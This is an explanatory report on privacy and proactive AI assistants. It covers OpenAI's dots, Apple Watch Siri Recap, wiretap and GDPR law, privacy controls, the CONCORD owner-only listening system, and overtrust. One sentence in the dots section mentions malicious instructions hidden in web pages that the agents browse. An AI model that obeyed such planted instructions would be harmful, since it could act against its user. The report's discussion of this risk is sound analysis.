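The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain these answers. In this theory, each setting, such as a family meal or a doctor's surgery, has norms for sharing information, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Nissenbaum describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the "transmission principle".

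When Mira tells Tom about the scan, she is both the sender and the subject. Tom is the recipient, the information is medical, and both understand that he will be discreet. If an assistant uses her remark to move the garage booking, its maker may become a second recipient, but Mira might accept that for the help. If the maker also uses the remark to sell advertisements for health insurance, it changes the terms on which she shared the information, even though the information and the recipients are the same.

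The survey fits this account reasonably well. Sensitivity depends largely on the kind of information, while comfort with a service depends partly on who will use the information and for what. Owners of voice assistants may have come to see a listening machine as a normal part of the home, although people who cared less about privacy may have been more likely to buy one. But the survey did not test Nissenbaum's theory, and a simpler explanation, that people weigh benefits against sensitivity, would predict much the same answers.

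Contextual integrity is more useful for explaining why a privacy filter is hard to build. Malkin and colleagues argue that a designer cannot simply label some conversations as private, because the same conversation may be suitable for one app but not another. They also ask whether a conversation can belong to several contexts at once, and what happens when the people in it have different expectations. If one of Tom's colleagues comes to dinner, the talk may move from work to family and back within a minute. Mira and the colleague may also disagree about what can be shared outside the room, and the colleague may not have agreed to let the assistant listen.

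### Assistants that read instead of listening

OpenAI's Dots have many of the same privacy problems without needing to listen to a room. A dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for some of its more expensive plans and extended them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus in December. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). In one demonstration, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery.

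OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives other examples of help users would not have to ask for. A dot might notice an unexpected increase in an internet bill, or find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less.

An assistant has to check every bill to catch the one that is too high. Suppose somebody receives 50 emails a day, and an assistant that reads them all finds one thing worth mentioning each week. It has processed 350 emails to make one remark, and many of the senders will not know that an AI system has read their messages.

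#### What dots read and what they may do

OpenAI's dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, according to Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that this memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

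OpenAI limits what dots do with this access. Keverenge reports that the dots' proactive background research uses read-only tools, which cannot change anything. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect a dot's work. In OpenAI's television example, the dot starts a refund request only after the user approves it. Users must always do tasks such as changing a password themselves.

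A read-only rule prevents a dot from cancelling the wrong appointment, but it does much less for privacy, because reading exposes the information. Reading can also lead to further disclosure. OpenAI's general rules for apps allow ChatGPT to use information from a connected app in its web searches. An app may also receive relevant details from the user's chats and memories. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the design app Canva for a business flyer and whose memories include that the business is dog-walking.

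Users can set ChatGPT to ask before reading from a connected app as well as before acting. These permissions only determine when ChatGPT asks, and the user has to disconnect the app to end access. Someone who wants unprompted help has a reason to allow reading in advance, because an assistant that asked permission for every background check would constantly interrupt them.

One approval can also let an assistant read a good deal of material later. Since December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved logins. Once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). OpenAI says that the AI model does not see the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. It also acknowledges that its defences against malicious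 instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but do not remove it.

#### What OpenAI keeps

ChatGPT's memory may store relevant information from a connected app unless that app or source prevents it, though it does not retain every detail. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on information from apps if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. By default, it does not do this for business, enterprise and education customers. These are ChatGPT's general rules, and some connected sources have stricter ones.

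OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a system for combining what ChatGPT remembers about hundreds of millions of users over several years. The system is partly meant to keep memories from becoming stale or wrong. This should improve suggestions, but an accurate, up-to-date profile also reveals more about a user than a collection of old chats.

Long memory can also mix information from different settings. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) calls this "context collapse" and quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who did not want a fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to influence prompts about work. Samir Ahmed, a manager at OpenAI, replied that only the user can see the memories and that users can delete any of them. His reply addresses access by outsiders, but not Willison's complaint that information from one part of life can turn up in another. A proactive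 assistant can mix settings in this way unprompted, perhaps while the user is sharing a screen with colleagues.

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's claim about its earlier agents that "you're always in control". The campaign group warns that AI companies and the data their agents collect will become targets for exploitation. OpenAI used that phrase about control again as a heading in *Introducing dots*. It describes approvals better than reading, because a user can stop a dot from placing an order but would find it hard to follow everything it has read and inferred.

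Meta launched a competitor, Muse, a few weeks before Dots. Keverenge says Muse is also meant to act across users' apps and services. It therefore probably has broad access to personal data, but it may not have the same read-only limit or the same rules on what data the company keeps.

Some users will think the help is worth the exposure. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) claims to have been one of the biggest sceptics of AI agents, but after setting up a dot and giving it no further information, Ortiz began to receive notifications that seemed amazing. This is one technology reporter's experience, but it supports the idea that people can underestimate such help until they have tried it. It also suggests that the dot already had plenty of information about Ortiz.

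The distinction between reading and listening may soon matter less. OpenAI plans to let dots join meetings, where they would take notes, answer questions privately and start follow-up work. They would process what everyone in the meeting says, including people who do not use ChatGPT.

### Solitude

An assistant can also intrude on people without collecting anything about them. The law professor Ryan Calo argued this in *People Can Be So Fake* (2010), drawing on psychological research suggesting that people react to machines with voices, faces or natural language partly as though a person were present. They may feel watched and judged, and change their behaviour. Calo warned that if such machines spread through homes and cars, people would have fewer chances to be alone and might become less willing to explore new ideas. Encryption does not prevent this harm, because the harm does not come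 from data.

Coggins makes a similar argument about robots. Coggins thinks most robot ethicists treat privacy as control over information, which leaves out some familiar intrusions. A stranger who asks about someone's family history can intrude even if the person refuses to answer. A house guest who stays too long can also intrude, even without learning anything new about the hosts. Coggins argues that people sometimes need to withdraw from others to live good lives. A robot that keeps engaging them when they want to be alone therefore reduces their privacy, even if it records nothing.

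The argument depends on people responding to the machine socially. People don't feel rude when they switch off a kitchen timer, even though it interrupts them too. Coggins's imaginary companion robot greets whoever walks past and starts friendly small talk, and ignoring it may feel a little like ignoring a person. Coggins also draws on a sociological argument that people need to know they can end an interaction without social consequences. On this view, an assistant that accepts "not now" without an apology or a follow-up question is less intrusive than one that acts disappointed.

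Coggins's best example is Kismet, a robot at MIT that imitated human facial expressions. Graduate students who shared a workspace with it put up a curtain when they worked late, because its gaze distracted them and eye contact prompted it to start an interaction. The story comes from a 2006 newspaper report and concerns only a few people. They might have done the same to block out a flashing screen. But they did want to avoid an interaction, and they do not seem to have been trying to hide what they were doing.

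Horvitz's rule covers part of this problem, since C can include the irritation of an unwanted greeting. It does not cover the feeling that somebody is present between remarks. If Calo is right, a robot with eyes could give a person an unwelcome sense of company even on a day when it said nothing.

Many people would welcome the company of a machine that speaks first. Someone who lives alone, for example, might like a voice that says good morning. Companies have sold several companion robots, including Jibo, Buddy and Miko, so at least some buyers were willing to have one at home. These cases count against treating every machine that speaks first as a threat to privacy, though they do not refute Coggins, whose argument concerns unwanted interactions. Calo's version needs a similar limit, because a sense of company harms only people who would rather be alone.

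Coggins notes that people may come to trust a friendly robot and tell it about their relationships and opinions, which its maker may then store. A person who welcomes the robot's company could therefore give up a lot of information without losing any solitude. By contrast, a talking clock that announces each hour can disturb someone's solitude without collecting any information.

People's wishes also vary. Somebody who enjoys a chat at breakfast may want silence after a difficult phone call, and two people in the same kitchen may want different things. An assistant could try to detect this from their voices, faces or movements, but it would then have to observe them more closely to know when to leave them alone. A switch that turns off unprompted speech avoids this extra observation, as long as people remember to use it.

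## Consent, recording law and privacy controls

Turning off an assistant's unprompted speech leaves its microphone on, so the device may still capture bystanders' words. Bystanders can't change the settings, may not know the device is there, and get none of the help. Apple brought this problem to a mass-market product in September 2026, when it announced two Apple Watch features that process nearby speech.

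### What the Apple Watch captures

Siri Recap listens all day, or at times and places the wearer chooses, and writes short summaries of conversations. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. Both features listen to their surroundings but don't start conversations. Both are off by default and were still in beta in early December 2026.

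According to Apple, the sound that Recap uses enters a buffer in the Secure Exclave, a part of the watch's chip that the operating system and apps cannot read. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to a similar compartment in the wearer's iPhone. The phone transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, dropping filler words and signs of tone. It then sends the condensed text, with some context, to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers whose data Apple says neither it nor anyone else can access. The servers return a summary. Apple says the devices delete the sound as soon as they have processed it.

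If a household talks for five hours a day at 150 words a minute, and Recap processes all of it, the phone could send nearly half the transcript to Apple's servers, or almost 22,500 words a day.

Live Rewind transcribes speech on the watch and phone. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. The watch also chimes, even in silent mode, to alert people nearby, but it does so after the words have been spoken, too late for a bystander to withhold them.

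Apple says Recap also protects bystanders by not labeling speakers, although a summary can include names that people said aloud. According to Apple, Recap gives priority to the conversation most audible to the wearer and tries to leave out financial data and identity numbers. Apple also bars under-18s from using either feature (Rijo, 2026, *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*), but this rule applies only to the wearer, not to a child sitting next to them.

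These protections did not work well in an early test. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes wearing a watch with the beta software over the Thanksgiving weekend. In a café, Recap summarised Cox's chat with a barista who did not know the watch was listening. While Cox was typing and paying no attention, it also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, and included the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. At home it captured a therapy session Cox's partner was having, and part of a phone call in another room.

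Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Test* (2026), which summarises Cox's article, reports that the partner said the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate. Cox also found that people sometimes could not hear Live Rewind's chime during a conversation, and that Recap gave them no signal. In response, Apple repeated its published statement that Recap favours the most audible conversation, which in a quiet café may well be somebody else's.

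IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) describes a CNN reporter's longer test, which had milder results. Recap usually left out names and details, and the reporter found it less intrusive than other AI wearables. Many summaries were too vague to be useful, such as "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". Recap also got a key health detail wrong when summarizing a private conversation between the reporter and her husband. These are two people's experiences with unfinished software, so they don't show how often Recap captures strangers or makes mistakes.

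Critics mostly accept that Apple has worked hard to protect the wearer. Fortuna (2026), in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, admires the engineering but argues that no chip design can solve the problem for bystanders. Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, quotes Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who says Apple's approach does little for anyone except its customers. Whittaker also worries that other companies will copy the idea with weaker safeguards.

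Apple compares Recap to the notes people have always been free to write from memory about a conversation. The comparison is fair for a meeting the wearer attended, but not for the café, because Cox had not noticed the conversations there and so could not have made notes on them.

### Who has to agree to a recording

The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording a conversation if one party consents, and many states follow the same rule. Others, including California and New Hampshire, require the consent of all parties. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that, under federal law, one party's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

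One-party consent must come from someone in the conversation, so it does not let a device's owner capture everything within earshot. Under the federal rule, Cox could consent to capturing the chat with the barista, but not the barista's conversations with other customers, because Cox took no part in those and nobody who did had agreed. The customers might still lose a lawsuit, because these laws generally protect only conversations that people can reasonably expect to be private, and a court might decide that loud talk in a café does not qualify.

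Apple's statement that its features "don't create audio recordings" may not settle the legal question either. Federal law covers interception, which means using a device to acquire what people say, whether or not anyone keeps the sound. California's rule covers eavesdropping on confidential conversations as well as recording them. A Privacy Forum post, *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, argues that laws in states requiring everyone's consent usually cover both. No court has yet decided how these rules apply to a watch that transcribes speech and deletes the sound. Lovejoy (2026) suggests in *New Apple Watch features may require new legal precedent for privacy* that one may have to.

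*State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reports that New Hampshire's Department of Justice said it was reviewing the features and had contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints. Neither office has accused Apple of breaking the law.

*Smart Doorbells and the Legality of the Audio Recording Feature* (2026) describes a 2019 shooting in New Hampshire that followed an argument between two brothers. Their sisters' doorbell had captured the sound, and because the state requires all parties to consent to recording, the court had to decide whether prosecutors could use it.

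### Voiceprints and European data protection

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software can use to recognise a person by voice. Before a company collects someone's voiceprint, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires it to explain in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and to get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An ordinary transcript is not a voiceprint, so the law is more likely to apply to an assistant that recognises voices to add labels like "Tom said" and "Mira said" than to one that doesn't try to recognise speakers.

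The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the processing of personal data whether or not anyone keeps a recording. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on how the law applies to voice assistants. The Board considers carrying out a request, improving the software, recognising a speaker and building an advertising profile to be separate purposes. It says a maker needs a valid legal basis for each, so permission for one doesn't cover the rest.

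The Board also says that activating an assistant by accident does not amount to consent. If a maker discovers that it has accidentally processed someone's data, it must check that it has a legal basis for each use and otherwise delete the data. The Board recommends that makers filter out background voices, keep voice templates on the device, and have assistants identify speakers only when the user asks, instead of continuously analysing every voice in range.

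Apple is not offering Live Rewind or Siri Recap in the EU at first. It is also delaying its new version of Siri on the phone and watch there, so holding back these two features doesn't show that Apple believes they would break the GDPR.

### The same dinner under different laws

Suppose Tom has an assistant that transcribes everything it picks up at dinner. Mira tells Tom and his colleague Daniel that the clinic has moved her scan to Thursday. Tom then goes to the kitchen for ten minutes, leaving the device on the table, and while he is away Daniel tells Mira he is looking for another job.

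In a state that requires one party's consent, Tom's consent covers the talk about the scan because he is taking part in it, but not the conversation during the ten minutes he spends in the kitchen. If Mira knows about the device and agrees to it, her consent covers those ten minutes, and the device may lawfully capture Daniel's secret even though he doesn't know about the device. If she doesn't know about it either, nobody in the conversation has consented.

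In an all-party state, Tom needs both Mira and Daniel to agree to be recorded. He could tell them about the device before they sit down, and a court might treat their decision to keep talking as consent. If Mira's mother arrives for dessert, he has to tell her too. Daniel may find it awkward to refuse his host, so an agreement that satisfies the law may not reflect what he wants.

If the dinner takes place in Illinois and the assistant recognises each person's voice, the assistant's maker probably needs a written release from Daniel before Daniel speaks, and Tom cannot sign it for him. If the assistant only transcribes, the state's voiceprint law probably doesn't apply, but its rules on recording conversations still might.

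In the EU, Tom would probably fall under the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity, but the exemption does not cover a company that processes the conversation for him. Mira's scan is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so the company would need her explicit consent or another narrow exception. It would also need a legal basis for processing what Daniel said, and he is entitled to information about how it uses his data.

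These answers are the same whether or not the assistant speaks during dinner. They also leave out much of what the guests would care about. Daniel probably worries most that Tom or their employer will read about the job search, but one-party consent would allow Tom to keep the transcript if Mira had agreed.

### The lawsuits so far

The big American lawsuits over accidental recordings began in 2019, and the companies have mostly settled or kept fighting without a final ruling on consent. The settlements do not establish what the law requires of future devices. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had agreed to settle a claim that Siri recorded users without their consent and that the recordings led to targeted advertisements. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. In July 2025, a federal judge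 in Seattle allowed Alexa users to sue Amazon as a nationwide class.

Newer cases concern AI that joins or monitors conversations on purpose. Plaintiffs sued the transcription company Otter.ai in 2025 over its meeting assistant. Bleicher and Landis, who are lawyers, reviewed three more recent cases in October 2026:

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | A voice agent answered a call to a restaurant, transcribed it and kept the data to improve its models | Filed in a California state court |
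| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | A note-taking app captured meetings without a visible sign to the other participants | Filed in a federal court in California |
| *Thele v. Google* | Google turned on Gemini features that could analyse private messages and meetings by default | Dismissed in July 2026, after which the plaintiffs amended their complaint |

The SoundHound caller heard a notice that the restaurant would record the call. According to the complaint, this did not reveal that a separate AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. If the courts accept that argument, a recording light may not be enough notice for a device that also uses speech for training.

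Granola allegedly captures sound directly from the customer's microphone and computer speakers, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. It can notify other people, but the complaint says the customer has to turn the notices on. The complaint also says Granola trains its models on anonymised meeting data by default on some plans. The customer can opt out, but someone without an account has no setting to change, much like a dinner guest in a home with a voice assistant.

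The court dismissed the first amended complaint in *Thele* because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or explained how the access had harmed them. It also said the plaintiffs could not seek an order against the features because they could turn the features off. That second reason would be harder to apply to a bystander, who cannot turn anything off, but a bystander might struggle even more to prove what a stranger's device had captured.

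### Processing speech on the device

Because the law often leaves bystanders with little practical power, much of their privacy depends on how makers design their products. Processing speech on the device protects people against the maker's staff, hackers who breach its servers, and anyone who demands stored recordings from the company. It does not protect them against the device's owner, so Tom could still read Daniel's remark on his phone even if it never reached a server.

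A feature described as "on the device" may also do only part of its processing there. Apple deletes the audio on the device but sends condensed text to the cloud for Recap. Apple says outside experts can check its promise that nobody can access this text, which is better than asking customers to take the promise on trust. The summary still goes back to the wearer's phone, and the wearer can export it to other apps.

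Amazon used to let owners of a few Echo models keep their voice recordings on the device. The Echo turned each request into text locally and sent the text to Amazon's servers. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, saying it was adding generative AI features that relied on cloud processing. Customers can still choose not to save recordings, but this setting applies after the sound has reached Amazon. Local processing may therefore be only a temporary protection if the maker can change it remotely.

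### Switches, signals and deletion

A mute switch can stop all capture, but only when somebody remembers to use it. For *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) interviewed people about an imaginary assistant. Many interviewees considered an off switch very important. Five interviewees admitted they would forget to use it. The researchers also cite evidence that owners of ordinary smart speakers rarely press the mute button. A guest may not know where the button is, or may hesitate to press it in somebody else's home.

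Indicator lights and chimes tell people that a device is capturing sound, but people can avoid this only by leaving or asking the owner to stop. These signals work best for short recordings, because people would probably stop noticing a light that stayed on all evening. The CNN reporter found that the lights on smart glasses and recording gadgets are not always easy to see. She usually asked before using a recording device, but found Recap, which has no light, harder to explain because it made no recording or transcript that she could simply describe.

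Some makers offer stronger protection. Limitless, which made a wearable AI microphone, built a "consent mode" for new voices, but it was off by default, according to media reports discussed by internet-ethics specialist Irina Raicu in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*. With a default like this, bystanders have to rely on the wearer, who needs the protection least, to turn it on.

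Short retention periods limit what a thief, a court or a curious relative can find later. Recap's wearer can have summaries deleted after one, three or seven days. This would not have helped Cox's partner, who saw the summary of the therapy session at the end of the same weekend. Saved and exported summaries can also outlast the limit. Apple keeps more from ordinary Siri requests. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that the company stores transcripts and may review some of them.

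Deleting the audio quickly also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Recap writes that Mira's scan found something serious when she said the opposite, nobody can play the conversation back to check. Keeping the audio for a week would let people check, but it would also expose everything else they said. A wearer could reduce the risk by treating every summary as unreliable, as Apple advises, but a relative who comes across one may not know to do that.

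### What 23 pairs thought of permission requests

Phones ask for permission before an app uses the camera or location, and an assistant could do the same before it uses something it has overheard. Malkin and colleagues tested this idea with 23 pairs of people who knew each other, mostly partners or relatives. Each pair joined a video call and talked about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a holiday. A researcher simulated a proactive assistant by listening to the call, searching the web and pasting results, such as weather forecasts and ticket prices, onto a shared screen. The results usually appeared 5 to 25 seconds after the remark that prompted them.

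The assistant's permission system worked in a fixed order. If somebody said, "Is it warm in Hawaii?", a weather app running in a sealed part of the system would identify the remark as relevant and pick out the word "Hawaii". The screen would then show a request to share that word over the network. The word would leave the sealed area only if the user said "allow".

Each pair tried three versions:

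- **Ask every time.** A request appeared whenever an app wanted to share something.
- **Rules.** People could also choose "always allow" or "always deny" for one app and one kind of information, such as locations for the weather app.
- **Learning.** The assistant asked once or twice for each app, then appeared to have learned what the user wanted.

The version that asked every time annoyed everyone. They liked Rules and Learning much better, because these interrupted them less. A slight majority preferred Learning to Rules. Some of them trusted the software to learn their preferences accurately, and some found the four choices in Rules too much to think about. Nearly half found Rules confusing. Some could not tell whether "always allow" covered everything the app might want or just the words they had used. Those who preferred Rules wanted more control, or did not trust software to decide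 for them.

The researchers then described another option, in which the assistant would approve every request itself and let people check the decisions afterwards. Many participants preferred this to all three versions they had tried, and participants generally valued freedom from interruption over finer control. But only a minority had used the review screen during the test, mostly out of curiosity. Malkin and colleagues conclude that this option would probably protect privacy poorly.

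Permission requests helped participants block some inappropriate attempts to use their speech. In each session, an app with no relevance to the conversation, such as one for bedtime stories, asked to use the last thing somebody had said. Participants refused most of these requests and allowed fewer than a quarter. But many thought the assistant had misunderstood them, rather than suspecting an app of trying to collect data.

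People's answers to the requests were also a poor guide to their privacy preferences. They refused legitimate requests mainly because they didn't need the help at that moment, for example when the assistant offered directions to a familiar place. A system that learned from these refusals might wrongly conclude that people considered their location private.

Almost all the participants in a study by Malkin and colleagues said they would adopt a proactive assistant. Malkin and colleagues report in their interview findings that constant listening did not generally bother people, who worried more about particular subjects or about the assistant buying things unasked. In their recommendations, however, they write that most people were uncomfortable with it. People may like the service and still not want it on all day. The sample was also skewed towards people who accept such devices, since everyone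 in it had agreed to let a researcher record them and 65% used a smart speaker.

The test provides little evidence about guests, because both members of each pair had signed up. It was also based on the assumptions that people could trust the maker with all the audio and that the permissions only had to control outside apps. Participants did not distinguish between the maker and outside apps. When asked about reading a credit card number aloud near the device, only one thought the permissions would be enough protection. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device.

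### Why asking doesn't solve the problem

A permission request is an unprompted interruption, so it has the same drawbacks as any other. The imaginary detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flagged 13.4 moments to speak each day, of which 3.6 were useful. If asking is worth 3 points when the user wants help and −2 when they don't, as in the LookOut example, asking each time produces 10.8 points of benefit and 19.6 of annoyance. The net loss of 8.8 points is worse than staying silent, but far better than the loss of 44.4 from speaking without asking.

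Refusing the request can stop an app from sending "Hawaii" to its servers, but by then the assistant has already transcribed the sentence and worked out what it was about. A spoken request can also reveal private information to everybody at the table, just as a spoken suggestion can, even if the user says no.

Asking before the conversation starts would avoid both problems, but people would then have to agree without knowing what they were going to say. Malkin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an assistant would normally wait for a wake word, but users could turn on proactive listening for one conversation or a short period. During that time the assistant would approve routine requests automatically, ask before doing anything with real consequences, and block financial and other sensitive subjects by default. Users could review its decisions afterwards.

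This would work reasonably well for a planned task. Mira and Tom could turn it on for ten minutes to plan a holiday and tell Daniel they had done so. It would miss the unexpected remark about the garage booking, and catching such remarks is what makes ambient listening attractive.

### Recording only the owner's voice

More than half of the pairs in the study independently suggested that the assistant should recognise voices and respond only to certain people. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONCORD, which takes this further by keeping only its owner's speech. CONCORD then requests the missing information from other people's assistants.

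Suppose Mira asks, "Can you pick me up from the clinic at half past ten on Thursday?" and Tom replies, "Sure, I'll be there." Tom's assistant would handle the exchange as follows:

1. **Recognise the voice.** The assistant compares the sound, in two-second stretches, with a model of Tom's voice. It discards Mira's question and keeps his reply.
2. **Use what it already has.** The assistant looks at Tom's earlier remarks, location and calendar to work out where "there" is.
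3. **Find what is missing.** If that fails, it notes that the plan lacks a place and a time. It checks the current remark and the five before it against a list of required details. A medicine, for example, needs a name, a dose and a frequency.
4. **Ask the other assistant.** Tom's assistant sends Mira's assistant a short question about the place and time. It does not ask for the whole conversation.
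5. **Decide what to share.** Mira's assistant estimates how close she and Tom are and how sensitive the answer is. It then answers, hides part of the answer, asks Mira with a private vibration, or stays silent.

CONCORD judges closeness partly from language. Titles such as "Dr" suggest a professional relationship, while pet names and vague references to shared places suggest an intimate one. It needs several signs of intimacy before it puts somebody in the closest group. These are its basic rules for sharing:

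| Relationship | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Share | Share | Share |
| Social | Share | Ask the owner | Withhold |
| Professional | Ask the owner | Withhold | Withhold |

Srivastava and colleagues tested the voice filter on sound from 232 YouTube videos, and it wrongly accepted another person's voice in 0.8% of cases. If other people talk near Tom for four hours a day and the same rate applies, his assistant would keep just under two minutes of their speech each day. That is close to the amount of speech in a household's 20 daily requests to a wake-word speaker.

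The results for the owner's voice are less clear. The paper reports that the filter recognised the owner 99.2% of the time, but also that it missed the owner about 12% of the time. These figures cannot both be true of the same setting. The 12% figure fits better with the strict threshold the researchers chose.

The researchers tested the remaining steps on about 5,700 synthetic conversations between two people, including doctors and patients, colleagues, friends and housemates. CONCORD found 91.4% of the missing details, compared with 46.2% for a language model with no special instructions. It wrongly flagged details as missing in 6.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the language model. It was worse at using local information. It spotted 78.3% of the vague references, but its explanations of them scored only 58.1% for similarity to the correct ones.

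CONCORD shared information in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate and withheld it in 97% of the cases where it was not. A competing method, which asked a model to reason and check its own answer, withheld information in 94% of the inappropriate cases but shared it in only 12% of the appropriate ones. A system can look safe by refusing almost everything, so CONCORD's high scores on both measures are an advance. It still failed to protect information in 3% of the inappropriate cases. At that rate, if other people's assistants sent Mira's assistant 20 inappropriate questions a week, it would wrongly disclose information about 31 times a year.

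Real conversations would probably be harder. The researchers had a language model write conversations with missing details built in, and they did not test groups. At a dinner for four, people talk over each other, and the "her" in "I'll ask her" could be any of several people.

CONCORD also creates risks that a simple microphone does not. It has to process Daniel's voice to establish that it is not Tom's. This conflicts with the European Data Protection Board's advice against continuously analysing every voice in range. Whether it also counts as collecting a voiceprint under Illinois law may depend on what CONCORD calculates and keeps.

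Discarding Daniel's voice does not protect what he says if Tom repeats it. If Tom asks, "So you're leaving the company in March?", his assistant will keep the question because Tom said it. One-sided capture also protects the owner's information less well than it protects other people's voices. The prototype used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that runs in the cloud, to interpret the owner's words together with location and calendar data.

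The greatest danger may be inside the household. CONCORD raises the sensitivity of a subject when its owner sounds evasive, but its basic rules let an intimate partner receive information at even the highest level. If Mira has told her doctor about a scan but not told Tom, his assistant could ask hers about a gap in the conversation and learn something she had chosen to keep from him. Participants in the study by Malkin and colleagues worried about this kind of disclosure, and gave the harmless example of a surprise party. The consequences could be much worse for someone with a controlling partner.

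CONCORD works fully only if the other person has a compatible assistant that has been listening too. Daniel can protect his privacy by not having one, but Tom's assistant will then miss Daniel's half of every plan. If such assistants became common, people might feel pressure to wear one so that their friends' assistants would work properly. More devices would then be listening at the table, although each would keep less of other people's speech.

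The controls differ most in how they treat the maker, the guest and the other members of the household:

| Control | Maker obtains the conversation | Device captures a guest without consent | Somebody finds an old record | Private information reaches others at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Prevents this if text stays local too | No protection | Protects the maker's servers, not the owner's device | No protection |
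| Mute switch | Prevents this while off | Prevents this while off | Prevents new records while off | Prevents new disclosures while off |
| Light or chime | No protection | Gives notice, sometimes too late | No protection | May prompt people to be careful |
| Short retention | No protection at the time | No protection | Strong protection unless somebody saves a copy | Limited protection |
| Permission requests | Little protection in the tested design | Little protection unless guests are asked too | Limits what apps receive and can keep | A spoken request may itself disclose |
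| Recording only the owner | Protects other people's voices | Greatly reduces this, with some errors | Leaves the owner's words and answers from other assistants | CONCORD may disclose secrets to a partner |

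## Whether human-like conversation leads people to trust too much

Privacy controls protect only people who use them, and someone who fully trusts an assistant may see no reason to. Trust also affects whether people check what an assistant tells them. It is hard to test whether people trust a human-like assistant more than it deserves, and many experiments measure whether people enjoyed a conversation but not whether it misled them.

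### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People may find an assistant human-like without liking it, like it without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it when it is wrong. For example, a very human voice may make someone uneasy, while someone else may enjoy chatting with an assistant but still look up everything it says. Others may tell a researcher that they trust it, then ignore its advice. Edwards (2019), in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, found little agreement on what trust in a conversational system means or how to measure it, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

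To tell whether people trust a system too much, researchers have to compare what people do with how often the system is right. A high trust rating isn't enough, because the trust may be warranted. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong answer from an AI system, and underreliance as rejecting a right one.

Suppose two groups of users hear the same 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, one group in a plain voice and the other in a human-like one.

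| | Plain voice | Human-like voice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| All answers accepted | 82 | 92 |
| Users' mistakes (right answers rejected plus wrong ones accepted) | 18 | 20 |

A researcher who counted only accepted answers would see the total rise from 82 to 92 with the human-like voice, but could not tell whether that was good or bad. The four extra right answers are a benefit, and only the six extra wrong ones are evidence of overtrust. A test of overall accuracy could also miss the problem, because the total number of mistakes hardly changes. The overtrust would matter a great deal if the answers were about doses of medicine, where accepting a wrong answer may be far worse than rejecting a right one.

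*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a real experiment, in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People who saw the advice in a richer interface followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% for a simpler interface. They also followed 64.6% of the incorrect advice, compared with 56.2%. The richer interface made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. For every 100 pieces of advice, they followed about seven more that were right and two more that were wrong. That is a net benefit if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but not if following wrong advice does four times as much harm as ignoring right advice.

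### Do people treat machines as people?

The usual explanation of how human-like conversation could cause overtrust is the "computers are social actors" thesis, which the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues put forward in the 1990s. According to this thesis, people automatically apply social habits, such as politeness, to machines. These habits are so well practised that social cues can trigger them without much thought, even when people don't believe the machine is a person.

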